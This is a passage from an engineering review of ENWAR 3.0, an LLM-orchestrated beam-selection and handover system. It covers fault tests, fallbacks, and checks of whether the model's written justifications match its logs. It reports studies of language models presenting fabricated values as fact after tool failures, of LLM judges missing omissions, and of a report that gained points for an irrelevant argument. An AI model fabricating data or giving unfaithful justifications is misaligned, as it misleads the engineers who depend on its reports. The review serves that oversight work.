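| Camera, LiDAR | Both | 85.6% | Camera | 98.1% |
| Camera, radar | Both | 84.2% | Both | 98.4% |
| Camera, GPS | Both | 83.7% | Camera | 98.1% |
| GPS, radar | Both | 81.9% | Radar | 93.7% |
| GPS, LiDAR | Both | 76.6% | LiDAR | 87.9% |
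| Radar, LiDAR | Both | 74.4% | Radar | 93.7% |
| Camera | Camera | 82.8% | Camera | 98.1% |
| Radar | Radar | 72.4% | Radar | 93.7% |
| LiDAR | LiDAR | 65.7% | LiDAR | 87.9% |
| GPS | GPS | 59.0% | GPS | 61.7% |
| None | Fallback | – | Fallback | – |

Losing the camera reduces the best beam accuracy the most, by 5.5 percentage points, while losing only the radar does not reduce it. Imperfect beam choices waste less radio power than one would expect from the accuracies, on average about 3.6% of the received power with radar alone and 4.8% with GPS alone.

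Blockage forecasts degrade more, with F1 falling to 61.7% when only GPS is available. A predicted blockage can trigger a handover, so a cautious system with only GPS would ignore these predictions and switch stations only when the second station's signal is stronger by the full margin.

These figures describe what happens when a sensor is absent. To decide when a damaged sensor is worth excluding, we would also need to know how accurate a version is when it keeps using that sensor. A camera with 31% of its signal impaired may still be more useful than no camera.

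### The learned selection policy

To test the learned policy that selects the agent versions, Nazar and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes, half with ideal sensing and half with random sensor faults.

| Policy | Optimal selections | Selections using degraded sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.2% | 61.5% |
| Rule-based | 67.1% | 38.7% |
| Learned | 86.6% | 12.9% |

The learned policy is clearly the best of the three on these measures, but the measures are doubtful. The main description of the rule-based policy, as choosing only among versions with healthy sensors, does not fit its 38.7%. An appendix instead describes it as taking the next available combination from a fixed priority list. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that learning beats a properly written rule.

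The random policy's 13.2% rate of optimal selections is also hard to explain, because choosing at random from 225 pairs of versions should find the single best pair only about 0.4% of the time. The test may have counted a selection as optimal if at least one of its two versions was the best, which would happen by chance 1 − (14/15)² = 12.9% of the time.

Similarly, half of the episodes have ideal sensing, so selections that use a degraded sensor cannot exceed 50% of all selections. The 61.5% therefore probably covers only the episodes with faults. If so, the learned policy used a degraded sensor in about one in eight of the selections in those episodes. A few of these may have been unavoidable, because the policy must always select a pair, even when all four sensors have failed.

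The policy's stated input is only the four flags, so a table like the one above could replace it entirely. This is an inference from the published description, and Nazar and colleagues do not propose it. Elsewhere they mention "memory features" among the inputs. If those features affect the choice, the table would need more rows or a separate rule for them.

The table matches the final action in seven of the ten sensor-fault cases that Nazar and colleagues list. In two of the others, the final action uses a less accurate beam version than the table does, and in the third, the final action selects a failed sensor. An engineer can check all 16 rows of the table in minutes. This check matters because a policy that always gives the same output for the same flags will repeat a wrong choice until the fault clears, which could take all night in fog.

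### When the language model or an agent fails

The best evidence on faults in the decision-making software itself comes from Dang and Gao's in-car system. When a call fails, the system falls back on fixed local rules rather than asking the language model to repair the problem. It applies these rules to known facts, such as the driver's fatigue or the battery level, to choose from a short list of actions, including a warning or directions to a rest area. If no rule applies, the system takes no vehicle action.

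Dang and Gao injected one fault into each of 30 scenarios, with three wordings per scenario, for 90 inputs in total.

| Injected fault | Fallback meant to handle it? | Inputs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| API failure (the model's online service returns an error) | Yes | 9 of 9 |
| Language-model timeout | Yes | 12 of 12 |
| Unavailable agent | Yes | 6 of 12 |
| Malformed output | Yes | 6 of 12 |
| Invalid execution request or invalid action | Yes | None |
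| Conflict between agents | No | None |
| Contradictory state | No | None |
| Attempt to override the model | No | None |

Overall, the system recovered 33 of 90 inputs, or 36.7%. In a rerun without the fallback, it recovered none. A zero in the table means none of the final actions counted as a recovery, but they were not necessarily dangerous. The samples are small, and the 12 timeout inputs come from only four scenarios. In a later trial with vehicle hardware attached, the system recovered four of six faults, and one of the two failures was again a conflict between agents.

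An API failure or a timeout raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program and triggers the fallback. If one input describes the driver as alert and another as exhausted, every program may still finish without an exception, so the fallback may not start. Detecting the contradiction requires a rule that compares the two inputs.

### Why plausible wrong data is harder to handle

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared how language models respond to tool faults with and without an error message. Six models performed 24 multi-step tasks while software injected a single fault into a tool's response. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%.

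They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had worked. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the faulty trials, they actually detected about (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44% of the wrong values.

An error message makes a failure explicit, but noticing a wrong value requires an expectation to compare it with. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by changing only what the tool returned when it failed. The models presented a false answer as fact in 35.2% of runs when the data were incomplete, compared with 16.0% when an explicit message said the data were unavailable. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the model reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as total revenue, when the true total was 48,750 dollars. A LiDAR scan with half its points missing could mislead an orchestrator in the same way, by making a blocked road look clear.

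Stronger models made fewer such errors but still made some. Across all faults, Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers in 25.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%, but DeepSeek-V4's rate rose to 27.2% when the data were incomplete. ENWAR 3.0 normally uses a 3-billion-parameter model, smaller than any that Kaynar and colleagues tested, and its control path leaves little time for reasoning. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their models from reasoning before acting, the overall rate of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

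Instructions help mainly when the model can detect that something is missing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool had not returned the requested value, adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers to about a tenth. But when Kaynar and colleagues told models never to invent values, false answers based on incomplete data went from 38% to 40%. Kraishan's instruction to check each result made no measurable difference either.

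Withholding suspect data works better than attaching a warning to it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 public research data services and found that 11 returned wrong answers that looked normal for at least one plausible mistake in a request. Models without protection passed on wrong answers in 74.0% of cases, and the rate stayed close to that when warnings were added. When software withheld the suspect value, the rate fell to 1.7%. Withholding a value leaves the system without an answer, so a control system that uses this method still needs a fallback. For ENWAR 3.0, the equivalent would be software that blocks any agent version that uses a flagged sensor.

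The software still has to detect the suspect value. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared each model's answer with the data it had received. Across all faults, the monitor raised correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3%. When data are incomplete, an answer calculated correctly from half a table matches everything in the log, and the monitor reduced false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

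A builder therefore needs checks based on independent facts. A car at 100 km/h travels 8.3 metres in a 300 ms cycle, so a GPS position that jumps 15 metres in one cycle must be wrong. After each beam change, the station can also compare the power it receives with the agent's prediction.

### Choosing a fallback

The main options are to hold the last command, switch to a simpler controller, bring the system to a safe stop, or hand over to a person. Each can be dangerous in the wrong situation.

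Holding the last command is safe only while the process stays within its limits. The time available is roughly the remaining margin divided by the rate of change. If a tank is 5 degrees below its limit and warming by 0.1 degrees a second, the controller can hold its command for at most 50 seconds. With a radio beam, the controller has much less time, because a nearby car can cross the beam in less than half of ENWAR 3.0's cycle.

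When an agent serving a moving vehicle fails, using its stored forecasts is better than repeating the last command. Nazar and colleagues tested their beam agent's forecasts up to five steps ahead, and the best version's accuracy fell only from 88.5% for the next step to 87.1% for the fifth. If the agent then failed for four cycles, the station could keep using those forecasts and lose little accuracy. The forecasts would not help if the car turned unexpectedly or the original sensor data were wrong.

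A simpler controller can run for much longer, but it must not depend on the part that failed. A backup program on the same processor as the language model will stop when that processor does. The simpler controller must also suit the situation. In the GUIDE spacecraft tests, the simple rule did well against one kind of guard and very badly against the other.

In ENWAR 3.0, ordinary code using the 16-row table could take over from the language model within the same cycle. If no request has arrived from the model after 230 ms, a timer starts the versions listed in the table. The slowest of these beam versions takes 61.5 ms and the handover agent 3 ms, so the decision is ready at about 295 ms. The sensor flags must be available before the timer runs out, and the code must ignore any request from the model that arrives later.

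A safe stop works for machines that are harmless when stationary. Stopping a warehouse robot is usually safe, but stopping a car in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing may be worse than continuing slowly. Stopping a cooling pump can cause the accident the operator is trying to prevent, and a spacecraft keeps moving after it switches off its engines. For a radio station, the nearest equivalent to a safe stop is telling the vehicle that the link is unreliable, so that the vehicle no longer depends on it.

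Handing over to a person works when the process can wait. Staff at an accelerator can take minutes to approve an experiment, but a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in the 10 seconds a driver might need to understand a problem. The system needs another fallback to keep the car safe during that time. A handover is also dangerous if the person sees only the language model's summary, which may contain the error that caused the problem.

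When a fault matches no known class, Dang and Gao recommend withholding action, keeping the log and alerting a person or an independently verified system. They did not test this, and withholding action is safe only if the controlled system stays safe without intervention.

### A fault-injection test plan

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. The plan below starts with single faults, because a test that combines faults is hard to interpret unless we know how the system responds to each one alone.

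1. Run each recorded situation several times without faults. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a difference from one clean run may have nothing to do with the fault.
2. Replay the situation with one response changed. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, do this by storing every tool response from a clean run, altering one and reusing the others for as long as the model makes the same calls.
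3. Inject each failure from the first table separately, for one cycle, for five cycles and for a minute. Confirm that the fault took effect. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, the incomplete-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired.
4. Repeat with silent faults, which return normal-looking data and no error.
5. Combine faults, starting with those that share a cause. Heavy rain can degrade the camera and LiDAR together, and a power cut can stop both an agent and the language model.

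The eight failures in the first table form 28 pairs, few enough to test them all. If two unrelated faults each affect 1% of cycles, they coincide in about 0.01% of cycles, or roughly once an hour in a system with 12,000 cycles an hour. Faults with a shared cause coincide far more often. There is little published evidence on simultaneous faults. Mazumder and Lia inject one fault at a time, and Dang and Gao did not test faults in combination.

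For longer runs, a builder can use the method of *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which sets a probability for each type of fault to produce a chosen overall fault rate. Raising that rate in stages shows the point at which the fallbacks can no longer handle the faults.

The following tests would suit ENWAR 3.0. The limits are illustrative.

| Type | Injected fault | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
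| Single | The camera sends no frames for 10 seconds | Within one cycle, the system stops using versions that need the camera |
| Single | The language model's request arrives 100 ms late | Code starts the agents at 230 ms and ignores the late request |
| Single | The beam agent stops for three cycles | The station uses the stored forecasts |
| Silent | The camera repeats one sharp frame | The system excludes the camera within two cycles |
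| Silent | The GPS position drifts by 1 metre a second | The system excludes GPS before the error reaches 0.9 metres, half a beam at 20 metres |
| Silent | The second station's estimated power is ten times too high | After the handover, the measured power exposes the error and the system blocks further handovers based on that estimate |
| Combined | The camera and LiDAR degrade while the language model is offline | Code runs the GPS-radar beam version and the radar blockage version |
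| Combined | All four sensors fail | No agent version runs, and the vehicle learns that the link is unreliable |

Each test needs separate scores for whether the system noticed the fault, whether it acted before the deadline and whether the result was acceptable. The score for the result should come from the recording where possible. In a study by Kaynar and colleagues, two language models agreed on 67% of runs when sorting them into types of behaviour, and on 94% when comparing final answers with known correct ones.

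After each repair, the builder should repeat the runs with that fault and the runs without faults, because a fix for one fault may do nothing for another or may cause false alarms. Mazumder and Lia found that adding retries to their weakest system raised its passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. Its passes on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 of 10 whichever fix they tried.

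## Checking that a justification matches the records and the action

A system can pass every fault test and still give false reasons for what it did. Engineers and investigators rely on those reasons to judge whether a decision was sound. Software can largely check whether the reasons match the records, because the log already holds the sensor states, the agents' outputs and the action.

### A claim-by-claim check

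The check takes one decision at a time, together with the log of its control cycle.

1. Split the justification into single claims, each either true or false.
2. Trace each claim to a logged value. If the log has no such value, mark the claim as untraceable. If it has two that disagree, mark the claim as disputed.
3. Compare the number, the unit, the time and the frame of reference, which is the point and direction from which a position or angle counts.
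4. Put the claims that pass into the decision rule and see whether it returns the action taken.
5. List the facts the rule needs, along with any logged facts that count against the action, and look for each one in the justification.

Splitting a justification into separate claims matters because one sentence can mix true and false claims. A sentence in ENWAR 3.0's handover report contains nine claims, four about each of two beams (its station, centre, width and power) and one that a particular beam is significantly better. A single verdict on the sentence would not show which claim is wrong.

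Any comparison of numbers has to allow for rounding. ENWAR 3.0's records give the second station's power as both 0.1492 and 0.14928. These differ by less than 0.0001, so they are the same value printed to different numbers of decimal places. The two figures for the first station, 0.1267 and 0.1226, differ by 0.0041, which is too much to come from rounding.

Errors in the frame of reference are easier to miss, because the number can be correct. Suppose a vehicle is 30 metres from the first station at a compass bearing of 52.92°, and the second station is 40 metres due east of the first. From the second station, the vehicle's bearing is about 318°. If the log stores only "bearing: 52.92", the checking software cannot determine which station the angle was measured from, so each angle's origin needs to be stored in the same field.

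The fourth step catches claims that are true but irrelevant. The radar may well be 42.1% impaired, but the handover rule doesn't use that fact, so the impairment can't justify a handover. The fifth step catches justifications that mislead by leaving something out, such as the fact that a lorry is about to block the second station too.

Code can handle steps 2 to 4 for any claim that has a field name and a value, and step 5 wherever engineers have written the rule down. Splitting free text needs a language model or a person, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. So does checking claims about what an image shows, or claims that use vague words such as "significantly". Builders can move some of these checks into code by defining terms in advance, for example by defining "significantly stronger" as at least 3 decibels stronger, or about twice the power.

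In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this division of labour on decisions under written rules, such as whether a contract permits something. A language model extracts the claims from an answer without seeing the answer key, so it can't use the key to fill gaps in the answer. Ordinary code then compares the claims with the key. On 360 answers, the code's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 84.2% of the time. When the code rated a justification complete, reviewers agreed 92.7% of the time, but it passed only 78.5% of the justifications that reviewers considered complete. The code always gives the same result for the same claims, so the disagreements must come from the extraction, the key or the reviewers.

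### How ENWAR 3.0's justifications earned their scores

Nazar and colleagues assessed ENWAR 3.0's justifications in two other ways, with human scores during priming and an automated score afterwards.

The human scorers gave each answer a total out of 10. They considered whether the beam, blockage and handover decisions were right, whether the choice of agents fitted the policy's output and the sensors' health, and whether the explanation was clear and complete. If the total did not exceed 8.5, they revised the prompt and the model tried again, up to 20 times. Across ten sessions, it took four rounds on average. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the text the model received. (The printed update formula adjusts the scoring rubric in whatever direction raises the expected score. Taken literally, it would make the marking more generous, but the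 accompanying text describes a fixed rubric.)

A single total score lets clear writing make up for factual errors. Nazar and colleagues don't report the weight of each part. If the three parts counted equally, an answer with full marks for choice of agents and clarity would pass with only 5.6 out of 10 for correctness.

After priming, Nazar and colleagues measured "reasoning correctness" on 750 prompts, 50 for each of the 15 sensor combinations. Fixed fields, such as the beam number and the handover state, had to match human-written reference answers exactly, while explanatory text received credit for having a similar meaning. Software measures this similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction.

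For the details, the paper refers to an earlier version of the system. There, Nazar, Celik and colleagues (2024), in *ENWAR*, define correctness as

correctness = w × text similarity + (1 − w) × F1,

where F1 measures agreement on facts and w is 0.25 by default. Suppose a reference answer contains ten facts, and a report gets nine right and one wrong. Its F1 is 0.9. If the text similarity is 0.98, the score is 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.92, even if the one wrong fact is which station should serve the vehicle.

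The table shows the published scores with all four sensors available.

| Configuration | Reasoning correctness |
|---|---|
| Plain 3B model with a fixed prompt | 69.4% |
| With the learned selection policy | 78.3% |
| With long-term memory | 81.9% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 82.2% |
| With priming | 82.5% |
| With reasoning, memory and policy | 84.9% |
| With priming, memory and policy | 86.0% |
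| Full system, 3B model | 87.3% |
| Full system, 70B model | 89.3% |

The four additions gain 8.9, 12.5, 12.8 and 13.1 points when made separately. These gains total 47.3 points, but the full system gains only 17.9, so the additions largely fix the same shortfall. Part of that shortfall may come from format or missing information rather than reasoning. Priming gives the model the expected report layout, which could bring its text closer to the reference answers. The policy supplies the choice of agent versions, which a plain model can't know, and the reference answers include an assessment of that choice.

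Model size made little difference to the scores. Nazar and colleagues calculate "gain per billion parameters", which falls from 29.1 for 3B models to 1.28 for 70B models, by dividing each score by the model size (87.3 / 3 = 29.1). Multiplying by model size recovers scores of about 87% for the 3B and 8B models, 88% for 32B and 89% for 70B. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, an average over 50 prompts would have a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the gap between the smallest and largest models.

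The 3B model is Llama 3.2 and the best 70B model is a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both are older open models, and current ones would probably score higher. A better model would not repair the score itself, which has several blind spots:

- It can treat a trivial slip and a reversed decision as equally serious.
- Two sentences that differ only in the word "not", or in which station they name, can have very similar embeddings.
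- It inherits any mistake in the reference answers.
- It can't establish whether the stated reasons influenced the decision.

The 2024 paper also has a measure called faithfulness, which is closer to record consistency. It is the share of an answer's claims that follow from the information the model received. The best result was 86%. In the published example, ENWAR scored 68.6%, so nearly a third of its claims lacked support. The measure penalises invented claims but not omissions, so a report with only one supported sentence would score 100%.

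### Auditing a report that scored 9.1

Nazar and colleagues print the final handover report from a priming session and the context the model had when writing it, so a reader can check the report claim by claim. The table covers the main claims.

| Claim in the report | Printed context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The radar is 42.1% impaired, above the limit | 42.1%, with a limit of 30% | Matches |
| All other sensors are usable, with an average impairment of 25.9% | The average only | The number matches but doesn't prove the claim |
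| The blockage has a probability of 0.9835 and has lasted over 1.5 seconds | The same | Matches |
| The first station's beam 40 has a power of 0.1226 | Both 0.1226 and 0.1267 | Disputed |
| The second station's beam 38 is "significantly better" | 0.7 to 0.9 decibels stronger | Too vague to check |
| Beam 38 covers the vehicle's bearing of 52.92° | The bearing relates to the first station | Wrong frame of reference |
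| The obstruction was not there in earlier frames | No earlier frames | Untraceable |

Three sensors with impairments of 35%, 25% and 17.7% would also average 25.9%, and one of them would be over the limit. The context lists only the radar as degraded, so the claim is probably true, but the evidence for it comes from the individual flags rather than the average.

The report's argument about the bearing fails even if we ignore the frame of reference. Beam 38 spans 48.3° to 53.4° and beam 40 spans 48.9° to 54.9°. Both cover the bearing of 52.92°, so coverage is no reason to prefer either. The report template also requires the vehicle's trajectory as seen from the selected station. After the handover, the selected station is the second one, but the report gives the trajectory as seen from the first.

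The power comparison may be incomplete as well. The handover rule compares the power received from each station, while the context calls its figures beam powers. In ENWAR 3.0's simulation, these are different quantities:

received power = transmit power − path loss + 10 log₁₀(beam power).

If the printed figures exclude path loss, an advantage of 0.7 to 0.9 decibels is tiny. With a clear path to both stations, it would disappear if the second station were 8 to 10% farther from the vehicle than the first. The blockage matters much more, because the same simulation formulas add about 11 decibels of loss to a blocked path at 20 metres and an assumed frequency of 60 GHz. The best reason for the handover would then be the loss on the first path, which the report never quantifies.

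The report also gives only one power reading for the second station, although the rule requires that station to be stronger for five consecutive steps. It doesn't mention whether the second station's own path is clear. The published rule doesn't require this, but an engineer reviewing the handover would want to know.

The handover still fits the stated rule, as far as the context lets us check. The first link has been blocked for long enough, and the second station is stronger whichever figure for the first is right. Someone who checked only the action would approve this decision and miss the faulty argument.

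The answer with the soundest reasons did not get the highest score in the session. The first answer scored 2.4, partly because the model had called two agents twice. The second scored 7.3 and justified the handover by the blockage and the second station's higher power, the two conditions in the rule. The scorers then asked for a fixed format with more headings, and the model filled the extra space with the argument about the bearing. That answer scored 9.1, and the scorers told the model to maintain that quality from then on. A builder who uses human scores should therefore have someone check the claims first, and award points for presentation only to answers that pass.

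### Auditing the 13 published edge cases

Nazar and colleagues also list 13 situations, including fog, GPS jamming and several sensors failing together. Each has a stated judgement and a final action. The action did not match the judgement in two of the 13, although Nazar and colleagues conclude that it matched every time.

In one case, described earlier, the action relies on a failed LiDAR although the judgement was to use the camera and radar. In the other, the camera and GPS have failed, but the judgement recommends them and describes the LiDAR and radar, the only two sensors still working, as degraded. The action correctly uses the radar and LiDAR instead.

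These could be typing errors, as someone may have copied an earlier row and not finished editing it. The mistaken judgement in the second case matches, word for word, the one two rows above, where the LiDAR and radar had actually failed. The mistaken action in the first case has the same two agent versions and accuracy figures as the case in which only the radar is noisy. Only the system's own logs could show whether the errors arose in the software or in the table.

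A third case has a different kind of mismatch. When only the LiDAR is unavailable, the system selects the camera-radar agent for the beam, but the 84.9% accuracy printed beside it belongs to the agent that also uses GPS. The selected agent's accuracy is slightly lower, at 84.2%.

In one of the handover cases, the action is right but the stated reason is wrong. The first link is blocked, but the first station is still the stronger one, so the vehicle stays connected to it. The reason given is that the second station's advantage doesn't exceed the threshold. But the published rule has no threshold during a blockage, so any advantage is enough to switch. If the second station were slightly stronger, the same reasoning would wrongly keep the vehicle on the blocked link. Step 4 of the check catches this error because the condition given in the judgement isn't in the rule.

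Comparing decisions can expose further problems. In the priming example, only the radar is degraded, and the policy selects camera, GPS and LiDAR for the beam. In the list of cases, only the radar is noisy, but the policy selects only camera and LiDAR, which is 2.9 percentage points less accurate. A policy that depends only on the four flags can't make both selections. Its memory of past faults might explain the difference, but then the justification should mention it.

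Nazar and colleagues chose the 13 cases to illustrate the system's behaviour, so the two clear mismatches among them don't give a reliable error rate. A simple program that compared the failed sensors, the judgement and the selected versions would have found both mismatches before publication.

### Using another language model as the judge

People can't read every report from a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour, so builders often use a second language model to judge the first one's reports. These judges are fairly good at detecting false statements but poor at detecting omissions.

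Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared how well LLM judges detect added or altered statements and missing facts. They used 500 pairs of medical notes, each pairing a correct note with a copy containing one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight judge designs rated the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50 to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector.

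Missing steps in an argument cause the same problem. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78 to 99% of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required calculation. The largest judge had 26 billion parameters and passed 95.3%, so these results don't establish how the strongest current models would do. An example in *LogicGraph* (2026) suggests why judges miss such gaps. A solution drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. A judge could likewise accept "the link is blocked, so hand over" by assuming that the second station was stronger.

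RGDT-Bench provides the most relevant evidence because its tasks combine a decision with reasons under explicit rules. In one example, two answers correctly reject the same claim. The first relies on a missed deadline that a valid waiver had excused. The second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Across six models, an average of 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete justifications, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst.

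Zhao and colleagues then tested whether 17 existing evaluators, 14 of them language-model judges, could tell complete justifications from incomplete ones. When all the answers were correct, the best evaluator had an AUROC of 0.577, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROC was 0.534, but it rose to 0.702 when wrong answers were included, so much of its apparent skill at judging justifications came from noticing wrong answers. If a system usually acts correctly, such a judge has few wrong answers to notice.

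The next table converts the published rates into counts for 1,000 correct decisions, 400 of them with incomplete justifications.

| Checker | Incomplete justifications caught (of 400) | Complete ones wrongly flagged (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 91 |
| Model trained on this task | 134 | 95 |
| Claim extraction plus code, with the answer key | 363 | 129 |

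The last row is only a rough estimate, and comparing it with the others is unfair because only that method had the answer key. Its rates also come from comparison with human reviewers on a sample that included wrong answers, while the other rows use the benchmark's own labels. The judges' instructions allowed them to excuse harmless omissions, but the labels required every listed ground, so some of the judges' "errors" are differences of standard. Still, a control system is in the same position as the last row's method, because its log and decision rule serve as the answer key.

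A judge that has to assess free text therefore needs to see the log. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judges check statements with and without the source material. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad items caught and the share of good items passed) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

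The judge doesn't need the whole log. In the same study, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it found with all of it. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In another test, giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9. The log of a neighbouring control cycle could have the same effect, so software should select the log entries by cycle number.

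Replacing the human scorers with a judge during priming, and letting the model revise its answers until the judge approves, could save time but make the answers worse. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar loop on tasks with explicit requirements. The initial answers met 84% of the requirements, but after revision on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the task, they met only 70%. Simply telling the model to revise gave 87%, and giving it an exact list of the unmet requirements gave 90%. Code that checks a justification claim by claim would provide such a list.

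### Asking the judge better questions

Asking a judge "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues got better results by first listing the facts a note should contain and then checking each one separately. A multi-step version of this method found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt with the same procedure found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The checks still missed most omissions, especially when the omitted fact still appeared under another heading.

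Checking should work better in a control system, although none of these studies tested one. Fox and colleagues needed a language model to work out from a conversation which facts mattered. For a handover, the rule already specifies them: the blockage forecast, its duration, the two powers and the number of steps for which the second station has been stronger. The judge only has to find each of these in the text.

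It also helps to ask what would happen if someone acted on the justification, instead of whether it is correct. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and a home it could live in. Either fact alone ruled it out. A language model explained that the assets were too high. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be denied.

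Arunkumar had three judge models rate 2,800 explanations each. Asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings hardly separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When the judges were asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma 4 31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8 27B. Even with the second question, a builder would have to test a judge against known cases before trusting it.

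Handovers can have the same structure. Suppose a bus blocks the first link and the second station is stronger by more than the full margin. Either condition alone triggers a handover. A report that mentions only the bus is true, but it wrongly implies that the vehicle would otherwise have stayed with the first station. Code can test this without a judge by changing the cited fact to "not blocked" and running the rule again. If the action stays the same, the report has left out a sufficient reason. This checks the reasons against the rule, whereas testing faithfulness requires changing the language model's input.

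### Filling in the justification from logged fields

The alternative to checking free text is to have software write the justification. When the handover rule fires, the program that evaluated it already has every value it used. It can put them into a fixed sentence:

"The action is a handover to station 2, beam 38. Station 1's link has been blocked for at least 5 steps (latest probability 0.9835). Power from station 2 has been higher in each of the last 5 steps (latest 0.1493 against 0.1226). Radar was excluded because it was 42.1% impaired, above the 30% limit."

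The software can't miscopy a number or leave out the five-step condition. It also can't cite the bearing, because the template has no place for it. Filling in the template takes almost no time, so every decision, rather than about one in seven, can have a justification as soon as it takes effect.

Arunkumar's results support taking the reasons from the software that made the decision. He asked three small models to explain to people exactly what would need to change to reverse a decision, but only 25 to 34% of the explanations cited facts that could reverse it. When software gave the models every applicable reason, the average rose to 95%. These tests covered access permissions and benefit rules, so the percentages won't apply to a radio station, but the cause of the low scores is the same. A model that works out the reasons itself may stop at the first true one, while the software that made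 the decision can list them all.

If a sensor reading is wrong, a template states it as fact. If the log holds two values for the same power, as in the handover example, the template prints only one. When a field's sources disagree, the program should therefore print the conflict instead of a value. A template can also become false when an engineer changes the rule but forgets to change the wording. Engineers can avoid this by building the sentence from the same rule definition that makes the decision, or by changing each condition in turn and testing that the text changes too.

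A more basic limit is that a template can state only the reasons its designers foresaw. It suits decisions that follow fixed rules, such as ENWAR 3.0's handovers. If the language model had discretion, for example to weigh a maintenance note against a sensor alarm, a template based on a fixed rule would give a clear reason unrelated to the model's choice.

In such cases, the model can choose which facts to cite while software supplies the values. For example, the model writes "power from station 2 exceeds power from station 1" with a field name in place of each power value, and the software inserts the logged values and tests the comparison. This prevents wrong numbers and false comparisons, but the model can still leave out a decisive fact, so step 5 is still necessary.

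Free text is still useful for observations that no field covers. The 9.1-point report includes a remark that two cars seem to overlap in the camera image, which might help an engineer investigate the blockage later. The system can store such remarks in a separate comment field, marked as unchecked, that neither the validator nor the official justification uses.

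## Testing whether the stated reason influenced the decision

A justification can match every entry in the log and still be unfaithful. The log records the facts that were available when the system acted, but it doesn't show which of them the deciding component used. For example, a justification might correctly state that a bus blocked the first path, even though the component that ordered the handover never read the blockage forecast.

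In ENWAR 3.0, the stated reasons could easily differ from what influenced the decision. A learned policy recommends the agent versions, and the language model writes its report seconds later. The model receives the policy's selection but no explanation for it, because the policy outputs only the selection. Nazar and colleagues still require the model to give reasons. If the policy leaves out the radar, for example, the model has to justify the omission.

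In the first answer of the priming example, the language model justified the policy's choice of the camera-only blockage agent partly on the grounds that cameras suit "semantic tasks in urban settings". According to the published description of its training, the policy received only the four sensor flags, so it could not have used that reason. The answer also cites the impaired radar, which may well be a real reason. An engineer can check by clearing the radar flag and running the policy again. If the policy then selects a different agent, the flag influenced the choice.

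### Which component decided

Before testing a reason, an engineer has to know which component made the choice. ENWAR 3.0 has several candidates.

| Choice | Likely decider | What a test should alter |
|---|---|---|
| Which sensors to exclude | Sensor-health classifier | Blur, noise and other signal statistics |
| Which agent versions to run | Selection policy, unless the language model departs from it | The sensor flags, then the policy's recommendation |
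| Which beam to use | Beam agent | The sensor data that the agent reads |
| Whether to hand over | Handover rule, unless the language model overrules it | The blockage forecast and the two received powers |

Engineers can settle the two uncertain rows by overriding one component's output and holding everything else fixed. Suppose the classifier has flagged only the radar, and the policy recommends the camera-only blockage agent. The engineers replace that recommendation with the LiDAR-only agent, which is less accurate but also has a healthy sensor. If the language model now requests the LiDAR-only agent, it is passing on whatever the policy recommends, whereas if it still requests the camera-only agent, it is choosing independently of the recommendation. The engineers can also do the reverse, keeping the recommendation and changing the flags in the language model's input.

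In the priming example for handovers, the text given to the language model already contains the conclusion and the two conditions behind it. The model can repeat those conditions faithfully. Its extra argument about the vehicle's bearing had no effect on the handover unless the model could have overridden the rule. Engineers can test whether it can by giving it a recommendation to hand over alongside powers that favour staying.

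When a decision follows a fixed rule, the rule's conditions are the reasons for it, and an engineer can read them. Testing matters more for learned components and for any choice the language model makes itself.

### Four tests and their scores

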